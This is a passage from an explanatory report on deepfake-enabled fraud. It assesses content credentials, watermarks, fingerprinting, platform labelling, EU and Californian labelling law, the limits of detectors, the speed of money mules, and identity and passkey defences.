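Anyone who receives the file can check it with software that recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the claim. The software then checks the signature using the signer's public key, which matches the private key but does not reveal it. Finally, it checks whether the signer's certificate, a document that links the key to a company or device, comes from an issuer on a trusted list.

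The last step matters most, because anyone can create a key and sign a file with it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust in a claim on the signer's identity. It also supports time-stamps from a trusted service, so software can check years later whether the certificate was valid when the camera signed the file.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The signer is usually a device or a program, so a signature from an editing program does not identify the person who used it. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification, lets a named person or organisation add a separate signature. A newspaper could use this to vouch for a photograph independently of the camera's maker.

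A camera can also sign a picture of a fake. If a fraudster photographs a screen showing a deepfake, the camera correctly records that it took a picture at that moment. The fraudster has not changed the file, so every check succeeds.

A signature also cannot show that a speaker is telling the truth. A real person can falsely promise investors returns of 20 per cent a month in front of a camera that signs every frame, and the signatures will still be valid.

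Signing devices can have faults too. In September 2025 a photographer discovered that Nikon's Z6III camera could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation was the right response, since nobody could tell from a signature alone whether someone had exploited the fault. But it also took away the proof from photographers who had used the camera honestly.

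| Result of the check | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, signed by a camera | This camera produced the file | Whether it filmed a real scene or a screen |
| Valid, signed by a generator | This company's software made the file | Who used it, and for what purpose |
| Invalid | Something changed the file after signing | Whether that was fraud or ordinary software |
| No signature | Almost nothing | Where the file came from |

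### What a missing signature means

How suspicious a missing signature is depends on how many genuine files have one. Let b be the share of all files that are fake and s the share of genuine files that still have a valid signature when they arrive. If no fake has one,

share of fakes among unsigned files = b ÷ [b + (1 − b) × (1 − s)]

With one fake in every hundred files, the formula gives these results:

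| Genuine files that arrive signed | Fakes among unsigned files |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |

When only 5 per cent of genuine files are signed, a missing signature barely changes the chance that a file is fake. Even when 95 per cent are signed, five out of six unsigned files are genuine. A bank or news desk that treated every unsigned file as fake would mostly be accusing honest people.

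An organisation can sign most of its own material long before most media worldwide is signed. The British government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its communications in October 2026, as Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes. If ministers' videos were always signed, an unsigned video of a minister recommending an investment would deserve suspicion. This requires the government to sign every video and platforms to keep the signatures in place.

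### How watermark detection works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a website removes the manifest. A simple watermark for a black-and-white picture uses a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. The software brightens the +1 pixels by a small amount a and darkens the −1 pixels by the same amount.

To look for the mark, the owner of the pattern measures how much each pixel differs from its surroundings, multiplies the difference by the pattern's value at that pixel, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, positive and negative results nearly cancel out. In a marked one, the average is close to a. The strength of the evidence is

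z = a × √n ÷ σ

where n is the number of pixels and σ is the typical size of the picture's own fine variation. The value of z tells the owner how many standard deviations the average lies from what an unmarked picture would give.

If a picture has 512 pixels on each side and a σ of 10, and a mark changes each pixel by one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, z is about 51, though few people would notice the change. If the owner flags pictures with a z above 5, the false alarm rate is about one in 3.5 million, so a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 290.

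If compression and resizing leave only 5 per cent of the mark, z falls to about 2.6 and the test misses the picture. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch it, but would also wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 160. Doubling the strength of the mark would bring z back to 5.1 without more false alarms, but smooth areas such as skin or sky might begin to look grainy. Watermark developers therefore have to trade robustness against picture quality.

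Google's SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), an encoder adds the mark to a finished picture, so Google can use it with any image generator, and a decoder looks for the mark afterwards. Developers usually train such a pair together, compressing or cropping the marked pictures before giving them to the decoder and penalising the encoder for visible changes. The pair learns to put the mark where it will survive and few people will notice it.

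Watermarks for speech work in a similar way, with changes too faint to hear.

### Removal and forgery

Watermarks withstand accidental loss of quality more easily than deliberate attacks. *MarkNull* (2026) tested several removal methods on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, using Google's chatbot Gemini to check whether the SynthID watermark remained. The watermark withstood one method but failed badly against more advanced ones.

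Twenty pictures are too few to give a precise success rate, but they are enough to show that a determined person can remove the mark, and a fraudster may need only one unmarked picture. Public checking tools make removal easier because fraudsters can use them to see whether an attempt has worked.

Researchers have also copied some experimental watermarks from marked pictures onto unmarked ones, which makes a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Scammers usually want fakes to look genuine, but someone accused of fraud could use a forged watermark to discredit a genuine recording of their call. A watermark on its own is therefore weak evidence in a dispute.

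### Fingerprint databases

To fingerprint a picture, the company that generates it computes a short code from what the picture looks like and stores the code in a database, without adding anything to the file. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the code changes only a little when someone compresses or resizes the picture, so a platform can compute the code of an uploaded picture and look for a close match in the database.

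Suppose the codes have 64 bits and the platform accepts a match when no more than 10 bits differ. If the bits behave randomly, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits on average and would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons. Each search of a database of a billion pictures would then produce about ten false matches, so large databases need longer codes or a second check.

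A fingerprint can identify only pictures already in the database. Once a platform has recognised the first copy of a scam advertisement, fingerprinting would work well against copies that reappear under dozens of account names, but it would not detect a fake that a fraudster made on a home computer for a single victim.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a January 2026 Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, compares fingerprints with watermarks and signed provenance. According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), the report warns that no single technology reliably separates AI-generated from authentic media, and that relying too much on any one could mislead the public. Combining the methods helps but still has limits, as The Decoder also reports. Andrew Jenks, one of the report's twelve contributors, was executive chair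 of C2PA in 2025, so the criticism comes in part from someone with a stake in the technology's success.

### What happens to marked files on social media

Some cameras from Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon can sign pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photos taken with the phone's own camera app. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) names Apple among the companies now engaging with such efforts. Several large AI companies add credentials, watermarks or both to their generators' output. So far, the system has been weakest when someone posts the file.

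Three tests measured this by uploading AI-generated material and looking at what the platforms did with it:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | None kept the credentials; one disclosed that the video was artificial |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, by May 2026 | More than 200 pictures and videos, on the same five platforms | 67% labelled on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube, about a third on TikTok; 15 of 105 pictures (14%) on Instagram |

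For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora and confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI as the issuer. Every platform then removed the credentials. YouTube, the exception in the table, put a notice in the video's description, where viewers had to click to find it. The notice called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

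Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted hundreds of items to test how often platforms label AI content, which gives a better estimate than a single video can. In its first audit, Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only material from its own tool.

Removing the credentials and failing to show a label are separate faults. A platform can read the credentials, label the post and then discard them, so viewers see the label but an investigator who downloads the file has no credentials to check. It can also read them and show no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

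By the second audit, every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator found that results depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), but Meta's record suggests that membership does not reliably predict what users will see.

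These audits were done under favourable conditions, since the uploaders used well-known generators and did not try to hide the marks. They were also done before new laws in the European Union and California took effect, so labelling may have improved since.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, pictures, video and sound, in a form that software can read. Systems new to the market have had to comply since 2 August 2026, while older ones had until 2 December (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also tell the people who see them that they were made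 with AI.

The Act leaves the choice of method open. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June that sets out detailed measures. Companies that sign it can rely on these measures to show compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. According to the Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, the video-avatar company Synthesia and the voice company Resemble AI.

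According to IPTC, which develops technical standards for the news industry, companies that provide generators have to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark under the code, and may add fingerprints or logs. They also have to offer the public a free way to check for their marks.

Someone with a suspicious picture may currently have to try each company's checker in turn. The code therefore requires signatories to make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027. The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC observes that no technology yet meets all four requirements.

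California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes, which applied from 30 September:

| | August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers with over a million monthly users | Any provider whose generator is publicly accessible in California |
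| Hidden mark in pictures, video and sound | Required | Required, and extraordinarily difficult to remove |
| Visible label | Providers must offer it as an option | No longer required |
| Free public tool | Must detect AI content from the provider's own system | Must verify the provider's marks; the provider may limit access to prevent misuse |

The hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. It must also be hard to remove, but only as far as is technically feasible, and the results with SynthID make that qualification important.

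The changes that could matter most for victims have not yet taken effect. From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, according to CalMatters. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, says users will be able to inspect this data on the platform itself. The platforms' duty addresses the failures the audits found. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and similar devices must let buyers include a hidden provenance record in what they capture.

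### How much do marks help against fraud?

A mark exposes a fraudster's fake only if three things happen:

share of fakes exposed = share made with a generator that marks × share of marks that survive × share of surviving marks that someone checks and shows

Indicator's second audit roughly measures the last two factors together, at 14 to 67 per cent depending on the platform. If half of all scam pictures came from generators that add marks, 7 to 34 per cent of scam pictures would be labelled. The figure of one half is made up, and the share labelled would be lower if people deliberately removed the marks.

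Fraudsters have many ways to make media that never carries a mark. Hawkins and colleagues counted tens of thousands of shared models for generating images of real people, and someone who runs such a model on their own computer can skip the marking step. The Washington Post reported that in 2025 even OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

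The laws do little to close this gap. California gives a provider 72 hours to withdraw permission or send a warning once it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies. A warned licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers need not monitor licensees, as Morrison Foerster points out, so a criminal who downloads a model anonymously has little to fear from this rule. A labelling law is also unlikely to deter someone already risking prison for fraud.

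Marks could still catch careless fraudsters, especially in advertising, because a platform handles every advertisement before anyone sees it. Many honest advertisers also use AI, so a platform cannot treat an AI mark as a sign of fraud, but it could look more closely at an advertisement with both an AI mark and a celebrity's face.

The same limitation applies to email. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from Claude. An email provider that could read the mark would find it in many ordinary business emails, and a fraudster might weaken it by rewording the message.

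Patchy labelling may help some scams. People who learn that platforms label AI-generated videos may assume an unlabelled one is real, which would make an unmarked deepfake more convincing than if no videos were labelled.

### Calls and identity checks

An ordinary phone call cannot carry a manifest because it is not a file. A watermark in a cloned voice would have to survive the line's loss of high frequencies, and the victim's phone or telephone company would have to check for it during the call. In the Fideuram fraud, such a check would have helped only if the fraudsters had used a voice service that adds a watermark.

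American telephone companies already use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's company attaches a signed statement about whether the caller has the right to use the number shown. This can expose a false number, but it doesn't identify whose voice is on the line, and a scammer calling from their own number would pass.

Identity checks are better suited to signatures because the bank controls the app. Young and colleagues propose strengthening devices with secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep keys out of reach of other software. An identity check could use one as follows:

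1. The bank's server sends the phone a new random number.
2. The camera takes the selfie and passes it directly to the protected part of the chip.
3. The chip signs the picture together with the random number.
4. The server checks the signature, the number and the phone's certificate.

A fraudster could not replay an old recording, because its signature would contain the wrong number or none. Injected video would also fail if no other software could insert pictures between the camera and the chip. The flaw in Nikon's camera shows why that condition needs careful testing, since a valid signature does not help if the device will sign the wrong picture.

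Signed capture would not stop a fraudster who holds a mask or a good screen in front of the camera, so the bank would still need a liveness check. It would also need to handle applicants whose older phones or ordinary webcams cannot sign images. If a fifth of honest applicants could not sign their selfies, few banks would turn them all away, and fraudsters would use whatever alternative the bank offered those applicants.

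## Why does detecting a deepfake so often fail to prevent the loss?

Correctly identifying a deepfake prevents a loss only if it leads someone to stop the money from reaching the fraudster. A detector has to check the file in the first place, someone has to take the flag seriously despite the false alarms, and that person has to act before the money is gone. Many frauds also contain no deepfake for a detector to find.

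### From a flagged file to a prevented loss

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that even a detector that never made a mistake might not stop people from being deceived. They would judge a defence by its attack prevention rate, the share of attacks in which the victim never completes the action the fraudster wants. A flag that arrives after the payment counts for nothing. Because some attacks fail anyway, they would also run similar attacks without the defence:

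gain = prevention rate with the defence − prevention rate without it

They have not yet run such a test, but two of their examples show why the comparison matters. A fraudster imitating a Ferrari executive failed because an employee asked a question the impostor could not answer. In Japan, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew in 2026 when the employer insisted on meeting in person. If a detector had flagged both calls, its maker could have credited it with two successes that were due to the employee's question and the employer's insistence on meeting.

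For frauds that do involve a deepfake, the steps multiply:

share of losses prevented = share checked × detection rate × share flagged in time × share acted on

Suppose, as an invented example, that detectors check the fakes behind 40 per cent of losses and catch 90 per cent of them. Half of the flags come in time, and someone acts on 60 per cent of those. Detection then prevents about 11 per cent of losses. A perfect detector would raise this only to 12 per cent, but checking the fakes behind 80 per cent of losses would raise it to 22 per cent. When the detection rate is already high and the other shares are low, raising one of those shares can prevent more losses than improving the detector.

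### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 applications, and its detector catches 90 per cent of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine applications. The table shows the results at two base rates.

| | 0.5% of applications are fake | 0.05% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 5,000 | 500 |
| Fakes flagged | 4,500 | 450 |
| Fakes that pass | 500 | 50 |
| Genuine applicants flagged | 9,950 | 9,995 |
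| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 4.3% |

The last row is the number of flagged fakes divided by the total number of flags, which is 4,500 ÷ 14,450 at the higher base rate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calculates that, with the same error rates, fewer than half of the flags would be right even if 1 per cent of applications were fake.

A flag is still strong evidence, since at the higher base rate a flagged application is about 62 times as likely to be fake as the average one. But staff have to examine each flag, and if that takes ten minutes, they spend 32 minutes per fake found at the higher base rate and almost four hours at the lower one.

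The detector in this example is also better than some real ones, such as BitMind's. Miyachi and Uys acknowledge that an independent audit found that public tools, including theirs, missed many fakes in practice.

Reliable base rates for deepfakes are hard to find, but payment fraud of all kinds is rare. Open Banking, the British body that oversees payments made through connected apps, puts fraud at around one in 2,500 payments across the wider industry in 2025. If fraud-detection software had the error rates in the example, only 3.5 per cent of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent.

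Test sets can hide this problem because they contain so many fakes. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of picture detectors, 79 per cent of the items are fake, so software that called everything fake would be 79 per cent accurate on the test but only 0.5 per cent accurate at the bank. Combining detectors doesn't necessarily help. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), one combination had a false alarm rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. The paper calculates that, as a result, if 1 per cent of items were fake, only 13 per cent of the combination's flags would be right, compared with 57 per cent of the single detector's.

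### When fraudsters try again

The table assumes that each fraudster applies once. If every attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing and the attempts are independent,

chance that at least one of ten attempts passes = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If each of the 5,000 fraudsters made up to ten attempts, about 3,260 would eventually get an account, instead of 500.

A fraudster's repeated attempts may not be independent, which can make success less or more likely. A detector that recognises the traces of one generator will tend to reject everything that generator makes. In the extreme case, one fraudster in ten has a generator that always passes and the others have generators that never do. The average chance of passing is still 10 per cent, but ten attempts are no better than one. But fraudsters may also learn from rejections. If their chance of passing started at 10 per cent and rose by two percentage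 points after each failure, 88 per cent would succeed within ten attempts.

A bank could allow only three attempts, which would reduce the chance of any succeeding to 27 per cent if the attempts were independent. But it would have to recognise that they came from the same person, and another bank might not know about them.

Refusing all second attempts would shut out the 9,950 genuine applicants whom the detector flagged by mistake. If the detector's errors were independent between attempts, allowing a second attempt would clear about 9,850 of these applicants, but it would also let through 450 of the 4,500 rejected fakes, almost doubling the number that pass.

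### Calls and messages that no detector checks

A bank can at least run every application through its software. It usually has no access to the conversation in which a fraudster persuades a customer to pay. In authorised push payment fraud, the British term for this, the account holder makes the transfer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, shows where such frauds began in 2025:

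| Origin | Share of cases | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 66% | 32% |
| Telephone networks | 17% | 28% |
| Email | 1% | 7% |
| Other | 5% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 24% |

The figures rely on the accounts of victims, who don't always know how a fraud began. The pattern is similar in Singapore, where scammers first contacted victims through messaging platforms in 27.6 per cent of cases, social media in 26.7 per cent and phone calls in 9.7 per cent, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

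There seems to be no published figure for the share of calls or video meetings that software checks for deepfakes. South Korea offers the best evidence on calls, because its telephone companies look for signs of scams in conversations. One of them, KT, also looks for synthetic voices. It analysed 14.6 million call records in the first half of 2025, fewer than one for every three people in the country, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*.

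Screening also has deliberate gaps. Financial News (2025) reports that SK Telecom, a competitor, does not analyse calls from numbers in the user's contacts or from registered businesses. This probably avoids many false alarms, but it would miss a fraudster who had taken over a relative's number. Scammers already exploit trust in known contacts on messaging apps, and Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in six months in which scammers used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to approach the owners' contacts.

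Checks on video meetings are probably rarer. In SAS's *Study*, a survey of 713 anti-fraud professionals, 25 per cent said their organisations used AI or machine learning against fraud, and presumably fewer check meetings for deepfakes. SAS sells anti-fraud software, but it has no obvious reason to understate how many organisations use it. Coverage may improve, since McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that several companies are adding continuous checks to live conversations.

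### How quickly the money leaves

Ho and colleagues measure timing by the decision margin:

margin = time when the victim can complete the payment − time of the warning

If a victim can send the money nine minutes into a call, a warning at four minutes leaves five minutes to stop the payment. An analyst who identifies the cloned voice the next morning may be too late, however accurate the analysis, because the victim could already have sent the money.

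Stolen money often goes first to a money mule, someone who passes it on for criminals, knowingly or not. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) examined £7.2 million that left known mules' accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. Of the money those accounts had received, nearly 28 per cent left within 15 minutes and another 25 per cent within an hour. Less than 15 per cent was still there after a day. These figures come from a single bank, but they suggest that flagging payments an hour after they arrive is too late for about half of the money.

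Published recovery rates depend heavily on which cases they cover. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) says that its recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases, or 58 per cent. The rate was 61 per cent for transfers within the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, which leaves about 52 per cent for international ones. The 58 per cent shows what banks can do when a case reaches them soon enough and with the right details, but the frozen sum equals only about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

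Across all reported scams in Singapore, police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to 24 per cent of the S$410.6 million lost. Freezing money does not return it to the victim, and the government doesn't track how much victims get back, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Amount of recovered and reimbursed to scam victims each year* (2026). In Australia, ASIC's *Anti-scam practices of banks outside the four major banks* (2024) found that banks recovered 20 per cent of the money customers had transferred.

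British victims of authorised push payment fraud got back 61 per cent of their losses in 2025. That figure includes refunds from their own banks, which compensate the victim but leave the fraudster with the money.

Late detection is more useful when fraudsters used the deepfake to open an account. If a bank discovers the altered selfie a week later and the fraudsters have not yet used the account, it can still close the account before any stolen money arrives.

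### What firms and victims do with a warning

A bank also has to decide how much suspicion justifies turning someone away. Let p be the probability that an application is fake, C the bank's cost of rejecting an honest applicant, and L its cost of accepting a fake. Accepting the application costs the bank p × L on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

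If C is €100 and L is €300, the bank should reject applications that are more than 25 per cent likely to be fake. The average flag in the first example has a 31 per cent chance of being right, which is enough to justify rejection. If the bank bears only €50 of the loss because victims elsewhere bear the rest, the threshold rises to 67 per cent and the same flag no longer justifies rejection.

A bank therefore has less reason to stop fraud when its customers bear the loss. At the banks ASIC reviewed, customers bore 96 per cent of scam losses. By the same formula, Meta's rule of banning advertisers only when it is 95 per cent certain of fraud would make sense if a wrongful ban cost 19 times as much as a missed fraudster.

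Sometimes a detector misses fakes because of the supplier's default setting. In *VendorBench-100*, the detector DRCT was better than any other open-source detector at ranking fakes above genuine pictures, but its cautious default threshold made it miss many fakes.

A correct warning helps only if the victim believes it. UK Finance says people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings, and that the first payments are often too small to look unusual. Singapore's police said some victims refused to believe they were being scammed even after relatives and the authorities had repeatedly advised them, according to Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*. It may also be reasonable to ignore an automatic alert if most alerts are false.

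But some victims do listen to warnings. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent of whom did not know it was a fraud. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million. A call from an investigator about a particular investment is presumably more convincing than an on-screen message that a voice may be artificial.

### Frauds that a perfect detector would miss

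In Singapore, victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8 per cent of reported scams, so checking the account holder's identity would not have stopped those transfers. A deepfake detector would also not flag stolen genuine footage or a typed message, like the one that began the Fideuram fraud.

In Britain, most losses to authorised push payment fraud don't depend on the fraudster imitating someone the victim knows. Of the £576 million that people lost to this kind of fraud in 2025, £437 million, or 76 per cent, went to purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. In these scams the victim pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be dishonest. Fraudsters posing as chief executives took £5.6 million, about 1 per cent of the total. Losses to fraudsters posing as bank staff or police officers were the lowest since 2020, even though cloning a voice had become much easier.

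A deepfake may still have contributed to some of the other losses, for example by showing a celebrity recommending an investment. But someone who takes payment for Pokémon cards and never sends them does not need a deepfake. Singapore's police recorded 605 cases involving these cards in six months, with losses of S$1.2 million.

Deepfake checks at account opening would also miss many mule accounts. About 60 per cent of those in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and about 20 per cent were more than five. Westmore and Owen conclude that criminals seem to prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks. Many of these accounts probably belong to real people who passed the check honestly when they opened them.

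A detector can also correctly flag a harmless file, such as an advertisement with a licensed avatar. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that a positive result gives little information about a file's origin or its maker's intent, and recommends using detection to prompt a closer review.

### The case for detection

Defenders of detection can reply that it does not have to stop every fake to make fraud less profitable. If attempts are independent,

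cost per successful account = cost per attempt ÷ chance of passing

Suppose each attempt costs a fraudster €20, including the stolen identity document, and an account is worth €280. If checks detect 90 per cent of attempts, each account obtained costs €200 on average and the fraud is still profitable. Raising the detection rate to 95 per cent doubles that cost to €400, so the fraudster loses money. A small improvement in detection could therefore have a large effect, although a fraudster might respond by moving to a bank with weaker checks or paying someone for a real account.

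A flag in one case can also prevent losses in others. In March 2025 an elderly homebuyer in Missouri received false payment instructions for more than $1.3 million, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, and the city's bank recalled it. A repeated face or voice could link cases in a similar way, as the mismatched selfie did at ABN AMRO.

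Investigators have also used AI to locate the infrastructure behind scam calls. The OECD's *AI System Prevents Large-Scale Voice Phishing Losses in South Korea* (2026) describes police doing this by analysing malicious phone apps, which prevented losses to hundreds of people.

Most published results for such systems also come from South Korea. KT estimates that its screening prevented losses of 71 billion won in the first half of 2025. The country lost 642.1 billion won to voice phishing in the same period, according to GSMA's *Case Study*, so KT's estimate equals about 11 per cent of that. KT based an earlier estimate of 16 billion won, equivalent to about 390 cases, on the government's average loss of 41 million won per case, Asia Business Daily reports. This method probably exaggerates the benefit, because some people who receive a scam call would have hung up even without a warning.

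KT's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Commsrisk, a telecommunications news site, reports that an early figure of 90.3 per cent covered only 1,528 cases that KT could verify. KT acknowledged false alarms, including some on genuine calls about bills.

Other results come from combining data and blocking payments or numbers:

- SK Telecom supplied call data to the bank IBK, which stopped 26 cases of voice phishing in a two-week trial, according to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing 26 Cases of Voice Phishing*.
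- A platform run by South Korea's financial regulator shared 148,000 records among financial institutions and prevented losses of about 19 billion won in three months, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Platform Prevents $13 Million in Voice Phishing Losses*.
- Reports of phishing to the police fell by 25 per cent, from 10,496 to 7,843, when KT and the police began blocking suspicious numbers, as Digital Today reports. The comparison covers six weeks before and after, so other changes could explain part of the fall.
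- UK Finance and a large online platform found 30 per cent more fraudulent advertisements when they shared intelligence. UK Finance does not give the original detection rate, so the platform may still miss most of them.

None of these results isolates the effect of detecting deepfakes, and none makes the comparison that Ho and colleagues recommend, between similar calls or payments with and without the defence. The Hong Kong government says banks there will use AI to simulate attacks on their own systems in a regulator's trial, which may provide some direct evidence on deepfakes.

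British card fraud suggests what better checks might achieve over a longer period. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case of remote fraud using stolen card details fell from £300 to £132, which UK Finance attributes partly to stronger authentication. But criminals learned to talk customers into disclosing their one-time passcodes, and the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. Total losses from this type of fraud hardly changed, at £432 million in 2016 and £424 million in 2025. However, people spent much more by card, and losses to all card fraud fell by about a third as a share of spending.

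## What prevents the loss when the fake is convincing?

The measures that work best against a convincing fake make an account or payment depend on something the fake can't supply. Login keys stored in the customer's phone do this and have the best results. For payments, the best evidence comes from Britain, where scam losses fell by about a fifth after banks became responsible for most refunds, although other changes may explain part of the fall. Training staff to recognise phishing has made very little difference.

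### Opening an account in someone else's name

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US national standards agency, set the rules for identity checks by federal agencies, and private companies often follow them too. This edition added controls on injection attacks and deepfakes. An organisation that checks identities remotely must look for signs that a video did not come from a real camera. It must also analyse every picture and video for forgery, test its software on known fakes and genuine files, and record how many fakes the software misses. In a live video interview, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face.

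The guidelines also limit how often some of the checks may fail:

| Error | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Face match accepts a different person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face match rejects the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Document check accepts a forgery | 1 in 10 |
| Document check rejects a genuine document | 1 in 10 |
| Liveness check accepts a mask, screen or photograph | Below 7 in 100 |
| Software misses injected or forged media | No limit |

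The strict limit on face matching applies to strangers who happen to look alike and offers little protection against a fraudster who has altered a selfie to match the passport. A provider can therefore meet every requirement and still accept some good fakes. NIST concedes that liveness checks and live capture of documents cannot stop every attack of this kind.

NIST also requires the organisation to notify the person named in the application at a validated postal address or phone number, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. This still works after a fake has passed every check. A letter could have alerted the people whose documents were used to open accounts at ABN AMRO, provided the bank took their addresses from an official record, not the application form. It would not expose a synthetic identity, because there is no real person to receive it.

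A bank can also search its records for faces that appear under more than one name. NIST allows such a search to produce a false match for at most one applicant in 1,000, so a bank with a million applicants might have to review up to 1,000 honest people by hand. It must not reject any of them on a match alone, since some will be twins. The search might miss a fraudster who alters his face enough each time, and it requires the bank to keep a large collection of faces, which a thief could use to make deepfakes. NIST tries to limit that risk by requiring explicit consent and a published policy on when the bank deletes the data.

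Reading the digitally signed portrait on a passport's chip deals with forged portraits more directly. A photograph of a passport, like those the would-be tenants sent, has no chip to read. However, someone who has stolen the passport itself could still present a deepfake of its owner.

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores a private key and identity details signed by a government or another trusted issuer. The phone proves that it holds the key, and the bank checks the issuer's signature, so the customer does not need to send the bank a selfie. A 2024 EU law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer one. But the issuer still has to identify the customer before filling the wallet, and a fraudster who deceived the issuer once could then use the wallet at many banks. There seem to be no published figures yet on how often this happens.

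Stricter checks can exclude people who have no passport, a poor camera or a thin credit record. To include them, NIST provides for trusted referees, trained staff who can accept other evidence. It expects some victims of identity theft to need a referee because fraudsters may have corrupted their records. Referees make the system fairer, but fraudsters can try to persuade them. NIST therefore requires annual reassessment of referees' skills and a record of why each applicant needed one.

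### Passkeys and account recovery

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of linked keys. The bank holds the public key, and the customer's phone holds the private one. To log in:

1. The bank's website sends the phone a random number.
2. The customer unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or code.
3. The phone signs the random number together with the address of the website.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

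A phone uses a passkey only at the web address where the customer created it, so it will not use the bank's passkey on a copy of the bank's website, however realistic the copy is.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a case in which a passkey would have left the victim with no password to type. A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to an imitation of her bank's website, where she typed in her login details, and the fraudster used them to take about €700.

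Google has published results for the method on which passkeys build. In *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019), Thomas and Moscicki compared extra login steps on Google accounts:

| Extra step | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

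A security key is a small device that signs in the same way as a passkey. People who buy one are probably more careful than average, so the last row may overstate the protection it gives. Many passkeys also synchronise between devices through an online account, so a thief who takes over that account may get the passkeys too. Even so, the difference between codes and keys is large and easy to explain, since a victim can read out only the code.

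Passkeys can stop phishing, and according to the Singapore Police Force, the national login system Singpass has offered them for this purpose since July 2026. They don't help when deceived customers make the transfer themselves, as most victims in Singapore do.

Account recovery is the main weakness. People lose their phones, so a bank needs a way to register a new one, often through a helpdesk. If fraudsters with cloned voices succeeded in one of every 50 helpdesk calls, a gang that made 500 calls would get into about ten accounts without breaking any passkeys. NIST warns that an attacker may also trick a customer into handing over the code that links a new device to their account.

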